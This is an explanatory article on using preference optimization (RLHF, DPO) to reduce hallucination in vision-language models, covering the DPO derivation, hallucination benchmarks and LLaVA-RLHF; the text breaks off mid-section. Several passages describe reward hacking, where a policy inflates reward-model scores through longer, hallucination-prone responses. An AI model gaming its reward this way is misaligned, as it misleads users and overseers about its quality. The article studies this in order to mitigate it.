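# Preference optimization for reducing hallucination in vision-language models

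## Hallucination in vision-language models and learning from preferences

Vision-language models (also called LVLMs, MLLMs or LMMs) are language models that take both images and text as input and answer in text. They often describe things that are not in the image, and any statement in a response that the image does not support counts as a hallucination. Preference optimization is a family of training methods used to reduce these hallucinations. A person or a program marks one of two responses to the same image and prompt as preferred and the other as rejected. Training on these preference pairs then makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. A model can hallucinate less after training because it uses the image better or because it mentions fewer things, and much of the research depends on distinguishing these two causes.

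Hallucination is common in vision-language models. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people mark the hallucinations in responses to 146 test prompts. GPT-4V, the strongest model they tried, hallucinated in 45.9% of its responses. Models have improved a great deal since, but it is still easy to make them hallucinate. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) took 118 photographs, erased an essential part of an object in each, and asked ten models whether the part was visible. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered correctly on 75.4% of the edited images, and the worst, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 44.1%. When the part was present, all ten recognised it at least 93% of the time. Most of Claude's errors were the answer "visible but hard to see", which is a milder mistake than a flat yes. The images are few and deliberately difficult, so these rates are a poor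 guide to how often the models hallucinate in everyday use.

### From image to text

Most vision-language models have three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model. LLaVA, an open model on which many hallucination experiments run, is a convenient example. Its encoder is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. As *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) lays out the steps, LLaVA crops the image to a square, resizes it and cuts it into 576 patches, and CLIP turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connector then converts each list into a vector of the same size as the vectors that stand for words inside the language model. In the original design, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the connector was a single matrix; LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network. The language model receives the 576 converted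 vectors, called visual tokens, followed by the tokens of the user's prompt. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

*Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes how developers train LLaVA in two stages. They first adjust only the connector, so that the visual tokens become usable input. They then adjust the connector and the language model together on example conversations about images. This second stage is called supervised fine-tuning or instruction tuning.

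The language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and whatever it has already written; it picks one, appends it, and repeats until it picks the end-of-sequence token (EOS), which stops the response. If $x$ stands for the image and prompt together and $y$ for a response with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the log-probability of the whole response is a sum over its tokens:

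$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy.

An absent object can be the most likely next word because the language model has learned strong expectations from text. Sentences about a bicycle in a street often go on to mention a person, so "man" has a fair probability whatever the picture shows, and the visual tokens sometimes lower it too little. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, gave LLaVA-1.5 a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and it produced the word "seven", as it did without the picture. On yes/no questions about objects, they also measured how much the image changed the model's output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. It was 1.20 where the model answered correctly and 0.46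 where it hallucinated. They conclude that the encoder is not at fault, because CLIP by itself judged the object's presence correctly in 83% of the failing cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their precision and recall figures imply that the object was present in about 82% of those cases, so a detector that always answered yes would have done nearly as well. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, count the encoder among the causes, for its low resolution and poor grasp of fine detail, along with training data in which most yes/no questions have the answer yes. One error can also lead to another, since a false word becomes part of the context for the next one; *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traces some absent objects to the earlier text of the response.

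### Kinds of hallucination

A photograph of a street shows one red bicycle parked against a brick wall on the right, a lamp post on the left, and no people. A model can get this picture wrong in at least six ways. The last column gives each type of error's share of the segments that human annotators corrected in the training data of Yu and colleagues. Responses in that data averaged 64 words and needed an average of 2.65 corrections.

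| Kind | False statement | What the picture shows | Share of corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "A man waits beside the bicycle." | No person | 41.2% |
| Position | "The bicycle is on the left." | It is on the right | 20.3% |
| Number | "There are two bicycles." | One bicycle | 16.5% |
| Attribute | "The bicycle is blue." | It is red | 10.0% |
| Action | "The bicycle is rolling down the street." | It is standing still | 5.3% |
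| Relation | "The bicycle leans on the lamp post." | It leans on the wall | No separate count |

Another 6.8% of the corrections were miscellaneous. These percentages come from one model's responses to one mix of prompts, so they give only a rough idea of the proportions for other models or prompts.

Researchers also categorize hallucinations differently. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) classifies number and position as attributes and treats relations as a separate category, while *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) classifies number and action as attributes and position as a relation. A rate of "attribute hallucination" in one paper may therefore include errors that another paper puts in a different category. Object hallucination has the most stable definition and is the easiest to check automatically, which is one reason so many of the metrics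 focus on it.

### Why good examples are not enough

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model a good answer and raises the probability of each token in it. Suppose the good answer for the street is "A red bicycle stands against a wall. The street is empty." After "wall." the next token in the example is "The", so the update raises "The" and lowers every other token in proportion to its current probability. It lowers both "A", which could have begun the false sentence "A man waits beside it", and "Nobody", which could have begun a true one, because the update does not depend on whether an alternative is true. The words "man waits beside it" do not appear in the example, so this training step does not specifically change the probability of "man" once the model has itself started a sentence with "A".

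A preference pair includes a false sentence in the training data and marks it as the one to avoid. Yu and colleagues argue that instruction-tuned models still hallucinate because they lack this kind of positive and negative feedback. Their experiments suggest that this is not the only cause. Supervised fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of image questions with human answers, also cut the hallucination rate significantly, even though such examples don't show the model which errors to avoid.

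Pairs also have a practical advantage, since people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### From comparisons to a reward

To learn from comparisons one needs some assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and makes the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depend on the difference between their scores:

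$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With equal scores the annotator is as likely to choose either response. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so comparisons can only ever reveal differences in reward. (The letters $w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser.)

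A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number, and they train it by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. If the reward model scores the faithful description of the street one point above the hallucinated one, the loss is 0.31. If it has them the wrong way round by one point, the loss is 1.31.

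The next step is to train the policy to write responses that score well, without letting it wander far from where it began. The objective for this has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The constant $\beta$ controls the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards unusual responses that the reward model overrates. This problem, called reward hacking, raises the score without improving the quality it was meant to measure.

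Early systems optimized this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and subtracts the penalty. It then raises the probability of tokens that led to a better result than another network, the value model, predicted. It also limits the size of each update so that the policy changes gradually. The procedure requires substantial computing resources. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that it keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

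### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the objective above and solves it on paper. Fix one image and prompt $x$, write out the KL term, and divide by $-\beta$. Maximizing the objective is then the same as solving

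$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

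The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting $\pi^*$ turns the expression to minimize into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

This solution is no use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ sums over every response the model could conceivably write. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

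$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. When $y_w$ and $y_l$ answer the same prompt about the same image, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is identical in both, and it cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

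(Two different images would bring in two different values of $Z$, a complication for methods that compare images.) What remains contains only probabilities that the models can compute. Putting the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and applying the same loss as for a reward model gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

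Each of the two terms inside the brackets is the implicit reward of a response, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$. It is positive if training has made the response more likely than it was under the reference model and negative if training has made it less likely. The gradient of the loss, which determines the update, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

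A training step moves against this gradient, so it raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one.

In the street example, the preferred response is "A red bicycle stands against a wall. The street is empty." and the rejected one is "A red bicycle stands against a wall. A man waits beside it." Suppose the reference model assigns them log-probabilities of −14 and −11, which makes the hallucinated response about 20 times as likely as the faithful one, and let $\beta = 0.1$. After some training, the policy assigns them −12 and −14. The preferred response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the margin is 0.5. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)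 = 0.474$ and the weight is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$. The table compares this state of the policy with three others.

| State of the policy | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as reference) | −14 | −11 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| After some training | −12 | −14 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Moved the wrong way | −15 | −8 | −0.4 | 0.913 | 0.60 |
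| Both responses less likely | −15 | −17 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |

The weight shrinks as the policy separates the pair, so training shifts to pairs the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weight can make the language model degenerate. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the weight shrinks. With $\beta = 1$, the second row would have a margin of 5 and a weight of 0.007, and the pair would have almost no further effect. The last row has the same loss as the second even though the faithful response has become less likely than it was at the start. This is possible because the DPO loss depends on the gap between the two responses, which can widen while both become less likely.

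DPO did well in its first tests, which used only models without image input. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, while fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve on the starting model. DPO is equivalent to the two-stage method only at an ideal optimum and under the Bradley–Terry assumption. Xiao and colleagues note that in practice it is more sensitive to noisy labels and weaker on prompts unlike its training data.

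What the model learns depends on how the two responses differ. In the street example, both begin with the same sentence, whose tokens have the same probabilities in each response, so that sentence drops out of the margin and the gradient. The update comes entirely from "The street is empty" and "A man waits beside it". If the two responses had been written independently, differences in wording unrelated to truth would also have affected the update.

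Even a pair this clean doesn't determine how the policy lowers the loss. The policy can rely more on the visual tokens, so that "man" becomes unlikely for this street but stays likely for a street with a man in it. It can also make "man" less likely after any picture of a street. The pair contains only one image, and both changes have the same effect on it.

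## How hallucination and detail are measured

Distinguishing a model that uses the image better from one that mentions fewer things requires two numbers: the share of things named in a response that are absent from the image, and the share of things in the image that the response names. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* that most studies of hallucination report mainly the first.

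### CHAIR

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) dates from 2018, when researchers usually scored a caption by its similarity to captions people had written. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) showed that such scores can reward hallucination. Training the captioning system TopDown directly on CIDEr, a standard similarity score, raised its CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

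CHAIR instead compares the caption with a list of the objects in the picture. The pictures come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined objects of 80 kinds and wrote captions. A program splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and maps each word to one of the 80 categories with a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. (It has a special rule so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog.) Two rates follow:

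$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The list of true objects combines the outlines with the objects named in the human captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone overstates hallucination rates. COCO outlines dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and caption writers leave out much of what they see. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) nevertheless describes the outlines alone as CHAIR's ground truth. Computing CHAIR that way counts some true statements as hallucinations.

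The combined list has gaps too. If a chair is in the picture but not on the list, a caption that mentions it gets a worse score, and this happens more often to models that describe more of the picture. Denser annotation of each image reduces the problem. Other hallucinations are missed because only 80 object categories are checked. COCO has only three kinds of fruit, so an invented pineapple does not count as a mention. False colours, positions, numbers and actions are not counted either.

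CHAIR originally had no measure of coverage, because Rohrbach and colleagues regarded captions as summaries that need not list everything. Later work often adds object recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption names. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* includes it to check that hallucinations do not fall merely because captions leave out content.

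### A worked caption

Suppose a photograph shows a person on a red bicycle and a parked car, and a model writes: "A person rides a bicycle. The bicycle is blue. A dog runs behind." The caption has four object mentions (person, bicycle, bicycle, dog), and the dog is hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 1/4. Counting each category only once leaves three objects, so the distinct-object hallucination rate is 1/3. The caption names two of the three objects in the image, so recall is 2/3.

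The F1 score puts accuracy and coverage into one number. With precision $P$, here one minus the distinct-object rate, and recall $R$, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table shows what happens when the caption changes.

| Caption | CHAIRi | Distinct-object rate | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, bicycle, bicycle, dog | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| The same, with three more mentions of the bicycle | 1/7 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
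| Person, bicycle, car, dog | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.86 |
| "A person." | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.50 |

Cutting the caption to "A person." brings both hallucination rates to zero and halves recall. Adding the car instead leaves CHAIRi unchanged, although the caption now mentions every object on the list. The false colour does not affect any number in the table. F1 ranks the two-word caption last, but only because it weights precision and recall equally. Someone who depends on the caption and cannot check it might well prefer the short one.

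The second row resembles real captions more than it appears to. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, studied the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and four models derived from it by preference optimization. Between 57% and 65% of the object mentions on CHAIR repeated a category already named in the same caption. The original model's hallucination rate was 14.4% by CHAIRi but 26.4% when only distinct objects were counted, because it repeated real objects more often than hallucinated ones.

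Word count is no substitute for recall either. RLAIF-V, one of the four trained models, wrote 93 words per caption and the original model wrote 90, yet RLAIF-V named only 2.2 object categories, compared with 3.2 for the original. Lee therefore compares models at equal recall rather than equal length.

### Why the prompt matters

CHAIRs rises as captions name more objects, even if the model is no less accurate about each one. If each mention had an independent 5% chance of being false, 23% of captions with 5 mentions would contain a hallucination, compared with 54% of captions with 15 mentions. Real errors are not independent, but the effect is large in practice. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave five early models two prompts with nearly the same meaning: "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description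 of the given image". Three of the models show the range of results.

| Model | CHAIRi, short caption | CHAIRi, brief description | CHAIRs, short caption | CHAIRs, brief description | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 10.5 | 18.8 | 32.7 | 62.7 | 64 and 91 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1 | 18.2 | 15.0 | 36.2 | 12 and 46 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 9 and 8 |

LLaVA has a lower CHAIRi than MultiModal-GPT with the first prompt but a higher one with the second. InstructBLIP does best by a wide margin, and its captions are eight or nine words long.

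Two CHAIR scores are comparable only if the prompt and the length limit were the same. Recent work usually prompts the model for a detailed description and limits it to 512 tokens. Lee and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) both do this, though even their prompts differ by a few words.

### Object HalBench and AMBER

Object HalBench is a variant of CHAIR that Yu and colleagues designed to give more stable results. It uses 300 COCO images and eight different prompts that ask for a detailed description. ChatGPT replaces CHAIR's word-matching program for extracting objects from each response, and Yu and colleagues found that it missed fewer objects and made fewer false matches. The benchmark reports a mention-level rate, which corresponds to CHAIRi, and a response-level rate, which corresponds to CHAIRs but excludes responses that name no COCO object from the denominator. Responses too vague to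 name such an object therefore don't affect the response-level rate. Neither rate measures coverage, and the benchmark uses the same 80 object categories as CHAIR.

AMBER does measure coverage. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images, partly from a COCO test set without public annotations, so that models were less likely to have trained on them. Annotators listed all visible objects, including background such as floors and carpets, from a vocabulary of 337. The model receives the prompt "Describe this image.", a program extracts the nouns, and nouns outside the vocabulary drop out. If $M$ stands for the remaining objects in the response and $A$ for the objects annotated in the image, the main scores for one response are

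$$\mathrm{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|M \cap A|}{|M|}, \qquad \mathrm{Cover} = \frac{|M \cap A|}{|A|}$$

A response's Hal score is 1 if its CHAIR score is above zero and 0 otherwise, so the average Hal is the share of responses with at least one hallucination. A fourth score, Cog, is the share of mentioned objects that appear on a separate list of absent objects a model might hallucinate from the scene.

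AMBER's CHAIR averages the hallucination rates of individual responses, while CHAIRi pools all mentions before dividing. If one response has three false mentions out of nine and another has a single true mention, pooling gives 3/10, or 30%, and averaging gives 17%. Cover and COCO recall also differ, because AMBER's annotators listed much more. Lee measured a recall of 80.5% on COCO and a Cover of 51.8% for the same model. These scores should be compared only with others from the same benchmark.

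The first AMBER results, from 2023, show how the scores can disagree.

| Model | CHAIR | Hal | Cover | AMBER Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 75.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 36.4 | 51.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 23.6 | 49.4 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 30.7 | 67.1 | 91.4 |

GPT-4V had a smaller share of false objects than Qwen-VL, but more of its responses contained at least one, probably because it covered much more of each image and so had more chances to make a mistake. The AMBER Score, meant as an overall grade, averages $1 - \mathrm{CHAIR}$ with the F1 score from a separate set of yes/no questions. It leaves out Cover, so naming more of the image than LLaVA-1.5 did doesn't raise MiniGPT-4's score.

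Wang and colleagues also cut the responses off at different points. Hal and Cover both grew with length, and hallucinated objects appeared mostly in the middle and later parts. A model that simply stops sooner will therefore look more faithful. Fazli and colleagues also found that hallucination and coverage rose together when they applied six methods that reduce hallucination without retraining. The correlation was 0.73 between CHAIRs and recall on COCO, and 0.70 between Hal and Cover on AMBER. These methods act while the model generates text, so the correlations may not hold for preference optimization.

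AMBER also makes errors. It can mistake the colour "orange" for the fruit, or count the "water" in "water bottle" as a separate, hallucinated object. But its larger vocabulary catches some hallucinations that COCO's 80 categories miss. GPT-4V, for example, tended to mention background elements that were not in the image, such as sky, sun and clouds, which are not COCO categories.

### Yes/no questions

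POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) avoids the problem of caption length by asking about one object at a time, with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Li and colleagues ask about equal numbers of present and absent objects, choosing the absent ones at random, from the objects most common in the dataset (popular), or from those that most often appear with the objects in the picture (adversarial). The last two methods target a known weakness, since roughly half of the objects that four early models hallucinated in COCO captions were among the ten most common in the dataset. The COCO version has 9,000 questions, and *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes an extended version with 27,000 questions on three datasets.

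Because half the correct answers are yes, a model that always answers yes has an accuracy of 50%, a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%. Its F1 is 66.7%, even though it hasn't used the image. Several early models came close to this. On the random questions, mPLUG-Owl answered yes 96% of the time and got an F1 of 68.1% with an accuracy of 53.3%. Papers such as *Generate, but Verify* (2025) still report POPE as F1, and 66.7% is the baseline for those scores.

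AMBER's yes/no part has 14,216 questions about existence, attributes and whether two objects touch. Precision and recall are computed for the answer "no", so a model that tends to say "yes" gets a much lower F1. The same mPLUG-Owl had an F1 of 18.9%. But all 4,924 existence questions ask about absent objects, so a model that always answered "no" would get every one right. High scores on those questions alone are therefore weak evidence that a model perceives images more accurately.

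Yes-bias also differs from model to model. In response counts published by Wang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 71.0% of questions and GPT-4V to 39.7%, while the counts imply that yes was correct for half. Training can shift this bias and thereby change accuracy. Lee found RLAIF-V 3.4 to 5.6 points less accurate than the original LLaVA-1.5 on POPE. Lee then adjusted the original model's preference between yes and no until it said yes as often as each trained model. This adjustment alone reproduced the trained models' accuracy to within 0.8 points. POPE scores should therefore be reported with the share of yes answers.

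POPE also tests only for the existence of objects. *H-POPE* (2024) extends the approach to attributes, and MME-Hall, part of a larger benchmark, covers existence, number, position and colour. All these tests name the object in the question, so they don't measure which objects the model would mention on its own in a description. Yu and colleagues rejected yes/no tests for this reason.

### Model judges and human annotators

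Answers to open-ended questions need a judge, and MMHal-Bench uses GPT-4. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark, which has 96 questions, one for each combination of eight question types and twelve object topics. The types include counting, comparison, spatial relations and questions about something that is not in the picture. GPT-4's public interface accepted only text at launch, so it rated answers using the names of the objects in the image and a human-written answer instead of the image itself.

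Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with human judgments on hallucination in 94% of cases, for responses from two models. One was the LLaVA model they had used to select the questions, keeping those on which it hallucinated. A judge that labeled every response a hallucination would have agreed with people on most of that model's answers, so the 94% figure is weaker evidence of GPT-4's reliability than it seems. Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 unreliable at judging hallucination on the same benchmark, because it can mistake a true detail for an invention when the detail is missing from the notes it is given. They kept its ratings for informativeness but had people judge the hallucinations.

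Sun and colleagues also concede that short or evasive answers can get high scores. One of their examples is a photograph of a parked motorcycle with nobody on it. When asked for the rider's gender, the original LLaVA said the rider was a woman. Their trained model answered that the image did not give enough information to tell, and that the rider could be a man or a woman. This evasive answer is better than a false one, but the correct answer is that there is no rider.

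They also recommend reporting LLaVA-Bench, which has 90 questions divided equally among conversation, detailed description and complex reasoning. GPT-4 rates each response alongside a reference answer written by a text-only GPT-4. The score is the model's rating as a percentage of the reference's rating, so it can exceed 100. Longer responses can inflate this score. In one of their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 86.3 to 93.4 but left the MMHal-Bench score unchanged, and they attribute the difference to longer responses that were no more faithful. If a model improves on both benchmarks, the gains are not just the result of shorter or longer responses.

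Human annotators can check every kind of statement against the image itself. Yu and colleagues built MHumanEval for this purpose from 50 Object HalBench samples and all 96 MMHal-Bench samples. Annotators mark each false segment and label it as an error of object, position, number or another kind. The published rates are shares of responses with at least one such error, so a response with one mistake counts the same as a response with ten. The rates therefore don't show how concentrated the errors are, which varies between models. The worst 46% of GPT-4V's hallucinated responses contained three quarters of its hallucinations, while for RLHF-V, the model that Yu and colleagues trained, the worst 65% did.

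Both benchmarks are also small, with 96 and 146 questions. For a rate near 50%, sampling error alone gives 95% intervals of about ±10 and ±8 points, respectively. The benchmarks can therefore be used to confirm a large improvement, but they are barely useful for ranking two good models.

### How large a reported gain is

Many papers state improvements as relative reductions. Yu and colleagues report that RLHF-V lowered the hallucination rate of its starting model by 34.8%. This figure covers only object errors on MHumanEval, where the share of responses containing one fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, or 11.7 percentage points. The share containing any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a relative reduction of 26%. On Object HalBench, the rate fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, which is 38.3 points or a relative reduction of 75.8%.

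How much a model appears to improve can depend on the benchmark. On Object HalBench, which tests descriptions of common objects, RLHF-V had a hallucination rate of 12.2%, compared with 46.3% for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. On MMHal-Bench, which asks difficult questions, human judges found hallucinations in 52.1% of each model's answers.

### The usual test model

Most of this research still uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. Lee's study uses no other model, and Fazli and colleagues add only LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, both also with 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-1.5-7B is a practical choice because it is open and small, and the many models trained from it share a starting point. But it hallucinates a great deal, and a method that removes its cruder errors may help less with a model that no longer makes them. Fazli and colleagues caution that larger or more recent models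 may respond differently.

Newer tests can show where current models still fail. Guo and colleagues compared ten recent models on photographs with erased parts, and all ten made mistakes, so the problem persists in models newer than LLaVA-1.5. But these models differ in their encoders, data and size as well as their training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of preference optimization. That requires testing the same model before and after preference optimization, and researchers still mostly use LLaVA-1.5 for this.

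## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Sun and colleagues released LLaVA-RLHF in September 2023. They describe it as the first vision-language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the two-stage method that combines a reward model with PPO. They also improved the supervised training data, but they published scores before and after each change, so readers can estimate roughly how much the human comparisons contributed.

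### Better supervised data

GPT-4 wrote the original LLaVA's 158,000 training examples from captions and object locations, without seeing the images, and some of the examples contain hallucinations. Sun and colleagues point out that even accurate examples can teach a model to hallucinate. In their illustration, a photograph shows a café sign that the person writing the training answer can read but the model can't. The answer "Roly's Café" then teaches the model to guess a name whenever it can't read one. Reinforcement learning could correct this habit because it scores the model's own answers. It would give a wrong guess a low reward and an admission that the sign is unclear a higher one.

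LLaVA-SFT+ was trained on 98,000 of LLaVA's conversations and 122,000 examples built from human annotations: 83,000 yes/no questions from VQAv2, 16,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA (a set of questions that need outside knowledge) and 23,000 captions from the photo collection Flickr30k. The other 60,000 LLaVA conversations were reserved for the later stages.

### Ten thousand comparisons

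LLaVA-SFT+ then generated new responses to the last question in each of 10,000 reserved conversations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared two responses at a time. They chose the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two were tied. The comparisons cost about $3,000, or 30 cents each. In the published version of the paper, Sun and colleagues put the total at $5,000, including trials.

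In one example given to the workers, the question is how a sleeping cat benefits from its surroundings. One response describes a white cat on a black couch with its front paws tucked under its chest, but the paws are actually in front of its chest. The other response mentions the couch but is mostly about cats in general, including that they like places as snug as their mother's womb. The explanation favours the general response because it gets nothing in the picture wrong. (The label above the explanation names the other response, apparently by mistake.) This is the right choice if honesty comes first, but it shows that the rule can favour a response that makes fewer claims about the image.

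The reward model combines honesty and helpfulness into one score. Its loss depends only on which response won, so a win on either criterion raises that score. Sun and colleagues considered building a separate reward model for honesty but left it for later.

The labels were also noisy. Two workers agreed on 69% of the comparisons in a test set, and one of the 28 workers supplied 4,006 annotations, roughly a quarter of the total. The final reward model predicted the human choice in 65% of held-out comparisons, which Sun and colleagues consider close to the agreement between workers. But a reward model could score above 69%. If each worker is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, two workers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Setting this to 0.69 gives $p \approx 0.81$, so a perfect reward model would match about 81% of the labels.

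### Why the plain reward model failed

The reward model started as a copy of LLaVA-SFT+. PPO then trained the policy on 72,000 prompts: the opening questions of the other 50,000 reserved conversations, 12,000 multiple-choice questions and 10,000 yes/no questions. PPO made four passes over these prompts, with a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$.

In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model it was initialized from, which already perceived images poorly. If the policy can't read a sign, a reward model with the same kind of encoder and the same training will probably struggle too. But the reward model can recognize a long, detailed response without using the image. Workers chose the more helpful response when neither had more hallucinations, so length and detail probably helped predict their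 choices.

A hypothetical example shows how this can reward hallucination. Suppose an extra sentence gains 0.3 points for seeming helpful but loses 1 point if the reward model detects that it is false. If the reward model detects one false sentence in five, the average deduction is 0.2 points, which leaves a net gain of 0.1, so PPO will make such sentences more common. If the reward model detected half of them, each would have an average net loss of 0.2 points, and PPO would make them rarer.

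When Sun and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 13-billion-parameter one that also received higher-resolution images, the policy's LLaVA-Bench score rose from 87.8 to 93.4, but its score on MMHal-Bench, which measures hallucination, stayed at 1.8. They attribute the LLaVA-Bench gain to longer responses, which makes it a case of reward hacking.

### Giving the captions to the reward model

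Their remedy, factually augmented RLHF, gives the reward model text about the image that people have already written. For COCO images this is the five human captions. For A-OKVQA questions it is three rationales, short explanations of why the correct answer is correct. If $c$ stands for this text, the objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, c, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

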